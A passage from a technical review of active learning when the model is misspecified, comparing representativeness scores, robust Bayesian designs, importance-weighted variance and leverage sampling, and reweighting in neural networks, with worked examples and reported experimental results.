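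The misspecification is severe compared with the earlier parabola example, because the curvature is large relative to the noise. The best straight line has a test error of 5.7. Least squares on ten random labels gives about 7.8 on average, so no selection rule could reduce the error by more than about a quarter. Ten evenly spaced labels would come very close to 5.7 without any score. Tang and colleagues did not compare against evenly spaced labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from information or de-amplification and how much from spreading the labels more evenly than random selection does.

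With a cubic term added to the truth, R-I and R-IDeA did worse than random sampling at $\lambda = 0.25$. With so little weight on representativeness, R-I behaves much like selection by information gain alone. R-IDeA's advantage over random sampling also shrank as the misspecification grew, but it did not disappear at the settings used for that comparison.

In the earlier task of locating two signal sources, where the learner assumed the wrong source strengths, R-IDeA had the lowest error in the main comparison even though its labelled inputs were the least representative of the test distribution. It also did best when the learner assumed the correct strengths. In that case $\bar f$ equals $f$ and there is no misspecification to counteract, so at least some of its advantage on this task comes from something else.

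The third task concerns the concentration of a drug in the blood. The learner chooses ten sampling times within 24 hours of a dose. In the simulated patients, the drug enters the blood at a single rate, but in the learner's model, 60% enters at one rate and the rest at a quarter of that rate. R-IDeA again had the lowest error in the main comparison and the least representative inputs.

The best settings differed between tasks. On the drug task, R-IDeA beat random sampling at $\lambda = 1$ and lost to it at $\lambda = 0.25$. On the source task, it lost at $\lambda = 1$. The best value of $\tau$ was 0.5 for the polynomials but 10 for the drug task at $\lambda = 1$. A laboratory would have to fix both settings before it has the labels needed to tell which values work, and Tang and colleagues leave an automatic way of choosing them to future work. Both scores also need a sample of test inputs,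 which a laboratory with a list of customer orders has but many learners lack.

### Robust Bayesian designs

Another line of work changes how much the learner trusts each label. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \exp(-\omega \times \text{loss}).$$

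The learning rate $\omega$ controls how much weight the data get. With $\omega = 1$ and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the update is ordinary Bayesian updating. The preferred loss gives less weight to labels far from a centre, such as the model's prediction, so one broken specimen has only a limited effect on the fit. The method also changes the selection score so that outcomes that look contaminated have less influence on the choice of the next input.

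Barlas and colleagues study two kinds of misspecification, outliers in the labels and a wrong assumption about the distribution of the noise. They measure the distance between the learner's predicted labels and the true ones. On a drug task where each label had a 50% chance of being an outlier, their method did better than both ordinary information gain and random selection. When the model was right, their method learned more slowly than ordinary Bayesian design, so it did worse. R-IDeA did much worse than the other methods on the drug task with outliers or the wrong noise model, but Tang and colleagues did not design it for those problems.

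Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of inputs as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an opponent then picks the true process that makes it least informative, staying within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model. The solution is a selection score with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and an updating rule that raises the likelihood to the power $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the method is nearly ordinary Bayesian design. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the opponent becomes so strong that no experiment is informative.

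They test a linear model whose labels have heavier tails than it assumes, and a model of counts that vary more than it allows. The table shows the error of the estimated parameters, averaged over 10,000 simulated experiments.

| | Random design | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, ordinary updating ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Linear model, $\alpha = 0.056$ | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Counts, ordinary updating ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
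| Counts, $\alpha = 0.115$ | 0.090 | 0.071 |

Optimised designs beat random ones in every row, but in the linear problem the mean of the labels is a straight line, so ordinary design already does well there and robustness adds little. The table also reports parameter error, not prediction error over a test distribution.

Neither method would help the straight line on the parabola. If the assumed noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, raising the likelihood to the power $\alpha$ is the same as assuming a noise variance of $\sigma^2/\alpha$, which does not move a line fitted with a vague prior. The score of Abdulsamad and colleagues for a single label becomes

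$$\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha\, v(x)}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and the score of Barlas and colleagues takes the same form, with $\omega$ in place of $\alpha$, when they use the weakened likelihood as their loss. The formula rises with the model variance $v(x)$ for every $\alpha$, so the learner still queries the two ends. In the linear regression experiments of Barlas and colleagues, most methods did indeed choose inputs at the extremes.

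Giving less weight to outliers could even make things worse when the assumed curve is wrong. If a learner has fitted a line to labels at the two ends of a parabola, a label at the centre will be far from the line. A robust update may discount that label as contaminated, although it shows that the truth is curved. A learner with the wrong curve needs a richer model of the mean, and Abdulsamad and colleagues point to other work that adds a flexible component, such as a Gaussian process, to the assumed model.

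## Sampling in proportion to variance and reweighting

Discounting surprising labels does not help when the model is a straight line and the true function is a curve. Another remedy keeps the straight line and still chooses inputs by variance, but corrects for that choice when fitting. The learner draws inputs at random, more often where its model variance is high, and gives less weight to labels from the regions it over-samples. This correction works even if the variance is unrelated to the error, so the method also tests whether variance needs to track error.

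### How the weights work

Let $q(x)$ be the density of the test distribution and $p(x)$ the density from which the learner draws its queries. *Importance weighting* multiplies each squared residual by $q(x)/p(x)$, so an input that the learner is three times as likely to query as to meet at test time gets a third of the weight. Averaged over the draws, the query density cancels:

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\big(\hat y(x)-f(x)\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx = \int \big(\hat y(x)-f(x)\big)^2\,q(x)\,dx.$$

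The right-hand side is the test error, so with enough labels the weighted fit approaches the best-in-class function $\bar f$, whatever the true function is.

The cancellation requires $p(x)$ to be above zero wherever test inputs can occur. Ordinary uncertainty sampling breaks this condition because it always selects the input with the highest variance, which leaves every other input with zero probability of being chosen. If all the labels are at the two ends of an interval, reweighting them cannot supply the missing information about the middle.

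### The straight line and the parabola with weights

With labelled inputs spread evenly from $-1$ to 1, the line's model variance is proportional to $1+3x^2$. Dividing by 4 gives the sampling density $(1+3x^2)/4$, which makes an input at either end four times as likely as one at the centre. For a uniform test distribution, the weights are $2/(1+3x^2)$, which equals 2 at the centre and 0.5 at the ends.

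The table compares this density with random sampling when the truth is $\beta x^2$. The noise term is the part of the test error that noisy labels cause when $n$ is large. Half weighting replaces each weight with its square root.

| Inputs drawn from | Weighting | Height of the line in the long run | Test error in the long run | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test distribution | none | $\beta/3$ | $0.089\beta^2$ | $2\sigma^2/n$ |
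| $(1+3x^2)/4$ | none | $7\beta/15$ | $0.107\beta^2$ | $1.71\sigma^2/n$ |
| $(1+3x^2)/4$ | half | $0.40\beta$ | $0.093\beta^2$ | $1.78\sigma^2/n$ |
| $(1+3x^2)/4$ | full | $\beta/3$ | $0.089\beta^2$ | $2\sigma^2/n$ |

Full weighting removes the harm of querying by variance, but its long-run error and noise term are the same as those of random sampling.

Sampling points in proportion to their variance does much less harm than always choosing the point with the highest variance, even without weights. For $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the unweighted fit outperforms random sampling up to about 1,600 labels, compared with about 155 when all the labels are at the ends.

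The half-weighted row shows a compromise that can help when there are few labels. Full weights can make a fit unstable, because a few labels from rarely queried regions may dominate it. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes choosing the power to which the weights are raised as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. The best power depends on things the learner does not know, including the noise level and the degree of misspecification. The usual methods choose a single power from the data, and the paper criticises them for ignoring the uncertainty in that choice.

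### Sugiyama's experiments

In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama (2005) showed that, with ordinary least squares, minimising variance alone is justified only if the misfit shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. This is because the extra squared bias from a poor choice of inputs is proportional to the squared size of the misfit, while the variance shrinks as $1/n$. In the parabola example, labels at the ends beat evenly spread labels only if $\beta$ is below about $0.12\sigma$ with 100 labels, and below $0.012\sigma$ with 10,000.

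With weights, the extra bias also shrinks as $1/n$, so the variance of the weighted fit is a valid criterion as long as the misfit tends to zero, however slowly. Sugiyama's method chooses the query density that minimises this variance.

The toy experiment fits a quadratic to 100 labels from $1-x+x^2+\delta x^3$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The test inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. Each active method draws its inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and chooses a standard deviation between 0.8 and 2.5 times that of the test inputs. The table gives the average test error minus the error of the best quadratic, multiplied by 1,000.

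| Method | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.04$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted design, weighted fit | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Variance-optimal design, ordinary fit | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Random sampling, ordinary fit | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model is right, the variance-optimal design clearly performs best and the weights reduce accuracy. A misfit of $\delta=0.04$ reverses this, although Sugiyama notes that the two true functions look almost the same on a plot. On the test distribution, the best quadratic has an error of only 0.04, in the table's units, on the second function. The harm comes from querying far outside the usual test range. At $x=2.2$, the cubic term is already 0.43, more than the noise standard deviation.

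Sugiyama then tested the methods on eight simulated regression data sets from the DELVE collection, each with 8,192 examples and eight inputs. The model was a weighted sum of 50 Gaussian bumps, and each method chose 1,000 examples to label. The weighted design beat random sampling on all eight data sets, by about 5% to 11%. The variance-optimal design with an ordinary fit was no better than random sampling on five data sets, and on one of those its error was 26% higher. It beat the weighted design on the other three, where Sugiyama conjectures that the model was almost correct.

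### Random designs that allow for misfit

Weighting removes the long-run bias but not the error that arises when a random sample covers some parts of the curve more heavily than others. Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, gives a large-sample formula that includes this error. Write $b(x)$ for the gap between the best-in-class function and the truth, and $h(x)$ for the leverage of $x$ in a fit to the whole test distribution, which is $1+3x^2$ for the line. The expected squared distance between the weighted fit and $\bar f$ is about

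$$\frac1n\int \frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)}\,h(x)\,\big(\sigma^2+b(x)^2\big)\,dx.$$

If the learner draws inputs in proportion to their leverage $h(x)$, the leverage cancels, and the result is $d/n$ times the sum of the noise variance and the average squared misfit, where $d$ is the number of coefficients. The result depends on the misfit only through this average, so the misfit's shape doesn't matter.

Noise contributes $d\sigma^2/n$ under both random and leverage sampling, but under random sampling misfit counts for more where the leverage is high. For a straight line, the misfit contribution is the average squared misfit divided by $n$, multiplied by a factor between one and four under random sampling and always two under leverage sampling. For the parabola, misfit contributes $8\beta^2/(35n)$ under random sampling and $8\beta^2/(45n)$, or 22% less, under leverage sampling.

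Azriel proved that $(1+3x^2)/4$ is the best sampling density in the worst case for fitting a weighted line, provided the noise variance is at most the largest average squared misfit one wants to allow for. In a simulation with a parabola, a noise variance of 1 and an average squared misfit of 1, the fitted line's squared distance from the best line after 50 labels was 0.099 with uniform sampling and 0.084 with this density. The best line itself has an error of 1, so the total test error fell by little more than 1%.

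Azriel also disputes Box and Draper's advice to worry more about bias than variance. That advice assumes an unweighted fit. Weighting removes the long-run bias, so the choice of inputs to label again depends on variance. The inputs must be chosen at random, however, because for any fixed set the worst-case error over possible true functions is unbounded.

If only noise matters, the best sampling density is proportional to the square root of the leverage. For the line, this lowers the noise term from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $1.90\sigma^2/n$, the lowest any weighted design can reach.

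That small gain is enough to show that sampling by variance can help even when the variance does not track the error. Suppose the noise variance is 10 and the true function is a straight line except for a narrow wiggle at the centre, with an average squared misfit of 1 over the interval. With many labels, the learner's error is largest at the centre, where its variance is lowest. Random sampling gives an excess error of about $21/n$ over the best line, while square-root-leverage sampling with weights gives about $20.4/n$. This advantage persists however many labels the learner collects.

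*Minimax robust active learning for approximately specified regression models* (Nie, Wiens and Zhai, 2018) tested designs of this kind, including sampling in proportion to leverage and to its square root. On the eight DELVE data sets, with 20 labels and a linear model, leverage sampling reduced error by about 1% to 6% compared with random sampling. With 200 labels and a quadratic model, the reduction was between 1% and 22%. A later method by Sugiyama, which chooses among normal densities, did worse than random sampling on some of the data sets. Nie and colleagues found that its weights could become so extreme that a few points dominated the fit.

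They report much larger gains on simulated inputs with very heavy tails, but part of the gain comes from how they measured error. In the most misspecified case, random sampling had an error of 20.6 and leverage sampling had 1.55, although even the best line for the whole population has an average error of 9. Leverage sampling could get below 9 only because they tested on the inputs left unlabelled. It had selected many of the extreme inputs where the line was worst for labelling, which removed them from the test.

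The case study predicts the thickness of lake and sea ice in Canada from the depth of the snow on it. Measuring the ice requires drilling a hole. The model fitted a separate line for each of 188 sites, giving it 376 coefficients. With 2,000 labels, leverage sampling had a squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for random sampling. With 300 labels, fewer than the number of coefficients, it did worse than random sampling (1.32 compared with 1.09). It again did better than random sampling when each site received labels in proportion to its number of records (0.89 compared with 1.14).

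### A guarantee for arbitrary labels

The large-sample formula gives an estimate of how many labels leverage sampling needs. The best linear fit's mean squared error on noisy labels is the noise variance plus the average squared misfit. The weighted fit's error is larger by a fraction of about $d/n$, so $d/\varepsilon$ labels should bring it within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. For a straight line ($d=2$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 20 labels.

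Computer scientists have proved a version of this for finite samples. Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, review the result that a number of labels of order

$$d\log d + \frac d\varepsilon$$

is enough with high probability, for any labels at all. The proof assumes no relation between inputs and labels, so it covers every kind of misspecification. Chen and Price removed the logarithm and showed that $d/\varepsilon$ is the best possible order, but their algorithm is complex, and Shimizu and colleagues saw no improvement from it in initial experiments.

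No deterministic choice of inputs can have such a guarantee, because an adversary who knew which inputs the learner would query could corrupt the labels of exactly those inputs and leave all other labels perfectly linear.

Independent draws can leave gaps in the input space by chance. Shimizu and colleagues make candidates compete in pairs, with neighbouring inputs meeting first, so that the learner rarely queries two inputs close together. Leverage still determines each input's selection probability. The method needed up to 50% fewer labels than independent draws to reach the same accuracy.

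Leverage sampling does far better than random sampling when a few rare inputs provide most of the information about some coefficients. Suppose the laboratory has a pool of 100,000 mixes, ten of which each contain a different rare additive, and the model has an intercept, a slope and one coefficient for each additive. Each of the ten mixes has a leverage of nearly 1, and the leverages of the whole pool sum to 12. A random sample of 200 mixes has a 0.2% chance of including any given one of the ten, whereas leverage sampling has about a one in twelve chance of picking it on every draw.

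These ten mixes matter only if the laboratory needs a very accurate fit. If ignoring an additive causes an error of 30 megapascals, the ten together add 0.09 to the average squared error. That is small next to a noise variance of 4, but it would be most of the error if the labels came from a nearly noise-free simulation. *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity* (Gajjar, Tai and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about an extreme pool of this type. The learner must find the rare inputs to meet a guarantee relative to the best fit, but not to meet one that allows a fixed amount of error, if the pool is large enough.

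Even when inputs are uniform on an interval, the leverage for a polynomial with $d$ coefficients averages $d$ but reaches $d^2$ at the ends. Random sampling needs on the order of $d^2$ labels for a reliable fit, while active sampling needs on the order of $d$. The difference is small for a line, where the leverage averages 2 and reaches 4, but for a polynomial of degree ten it averages 11 and reaches 121.

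Gajjar, Tai and colleagues extended the method to models that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, as a single artificial neuron does. The number of labels still grows in proportion to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker because it allows an error several times that of the best such model, plus a small additional term.

*Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adapts leverage sampling to problems with known limits on the coefficients. If a coefficient must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, labels that mainly help to estimate it are of little use. The method encloses the permitted coefficients in an ellipsoid and adds a penalty based on the ellipsoid's shape to the leverage formula. The result has the same form as the model variance of a Bayesian learner whose prior is tight in the restricted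 directions.

The number of labels then depends on an effective dimension, which is at most $d$ and can be far smaller. If the permitted set is convex (it contains every point between any two of its members), the number grows as $1/\varepsilon$. For other sets it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and provably no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even one that uses earlier labels to choose later queries. An example is a problem in which every coefficient must be $-1$ or $1$.

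One of their experiments predicts the temperature at the middle of a heated rod with a polynomial of 35 terms. With 35 labels, the new method's median error was 1.243 times that of the best polynomial of that form. The ratio for uniform random sampling was 1.330, which was still lower than for ordinary leverage sampling. A guarantee that holds up to an unspecified constant therefore does not ensure an advantage when there are as few labels as coefficients.

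### What knowledge of the error adds

Leverage sampling ignores the learner's errors. Azriel's formula also shows how much a learner could gain by knowing them. The ideal query density is proportional to

$$q(x)\sqrt{h(x)\,\big(\sigma^2+b(x)^2\big)},$$

so an input deserves more queries if both its leverage and its error are large. For the parabola without noise, this density lowers the excess error from $0.229\beta^2/n$ under random sampling to $0.138\beta^2/n$. But the best line's own error of $0.089\beta^2$ remains, so after 100 labels the test error falls by only about 1%. Unlike the perfect score in the previous section, this rule does not lead the learner to the wrong line, because the weights undo the effect of the choice.

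Knowing the error matters more when the goal is to estimate a single number, such as the average strength of all mixes in the pool. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) studies this problem. A model predicts every label, and the estimate corrects the average prediction using the errors on the labelled examples, each divided by the probability of labelling that example. The estimate is most precise when this probability is proportional to the square root of the example's expected squared error.

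Suppose the expected squared error is 4 for half the pool and 1 for the other half, and the budget covers 10% of the pool. Labelling every point with equal probability adds 22.5 to the variance of the estimate. The ideal rule labels 13.3% of the first half and 6.7% of the second, and adds 20. If the uncertainty scores rank the halves in the wrong order, so that the learner swaps these rates, the figure rises to 31.25. The estimate is still correct on average, because the weights use the actual labelling probabilities. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach to statistics computed over groups of observations, where a misspecified model also reduces precision but not validity.

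Li and colleagues limit the loss by mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with uniform ones, in a proportion that they estimate from the model's errors. If that estimate is consistent, the mixture is at least as precise in large samples as either rule alone. In a test on presidential approval in a Pew survey, they trained the model on little data so that its uncertainty estimates would be poor. Sampling by uncertainty was then less precise than uniform sampling, and the mixture was more precise than both. All three methods produced confidence intervals with the intended 90% coverage.

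Here, whether selecting points by uncertainty helps depends on whether predictive variance tracks true error. The prediction problem differs because leverage measures how much information a label provides about the learner's coefficients, which is useful even without any information about the learner's errors.

### Weights and neural networks

The simple weight $q(x)/p(x)$ assumes that every draw comes from the same fixed distribution. In pool-based active learning, the pool shrinks and the probabilities change after each label, so that simple weight no longer gives an unbiased estimate. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* derives one that does. If the pool starts with $N$ inputs, the budget is $M$ labels, and the learner picked the $m$-th input with probability $p_m$, the weight is

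$$1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,p_m}-1\right).$$

When the learner picks every input with equal probability, every weight is 1. With a pool of 100 and a budget of 10, the first input picked gets a weight of 0.27 if the learner picked it with five times the uniform probability, and 4.64 if it picked it with a fifth of that probability. A rule that always takes the top-scoring input needs some randomness before its picks can be reweighted, such as choosing uniformly at random in a small share of rounds.

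Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that these weights reduced the test error of linear regression on non-linear data. They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify digit images, using an unbalanced data set with noisy labels. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without raising its variance, but the network did slightly worse on test images than one trained without weights. In variations on the experiment, training with weights gave similar or slightly worse results.

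They explained that two biases partly cancel. Overfitting makes a network's loss lower on its training data than on new data, while active learning raises the training loss by selecting unusually hard examples. The weights correct only for the selection of hard examples, which leaves the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it. They recommended using the weights when overfitting is likely to be small, and when using active learning to measure the performance of a trained model.

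*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation with networks that average over different depths and favour shallow ones when data are scarce. These networks overfitted less than those with dropout, a common way to approximate a Bayesian network, so by this explanation the weights should have helped. On nine regression data sets, the weights removed the bias but made almost no difference to the test results. The test is less decisive than it seems, because the paper gives contradictory accounts of whether overfitting or active learning caused the larger bias on the data sets it shows.

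Murray and colleagues proposed that the weights reduce bias but add variance, and that these effects offset each other. They also objected that overfitting appears in the model's variance, which adds to the squared bias and so cannot cancel it.

A simpler reason applies to any network that can fit all its labels exactly. An exact fit has zero loss whatever the sample weights are, so they can only influence which of the many exact fits training finds. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a parabola must have larger errors in some places to have smaller ones in others, and the weights determine where.
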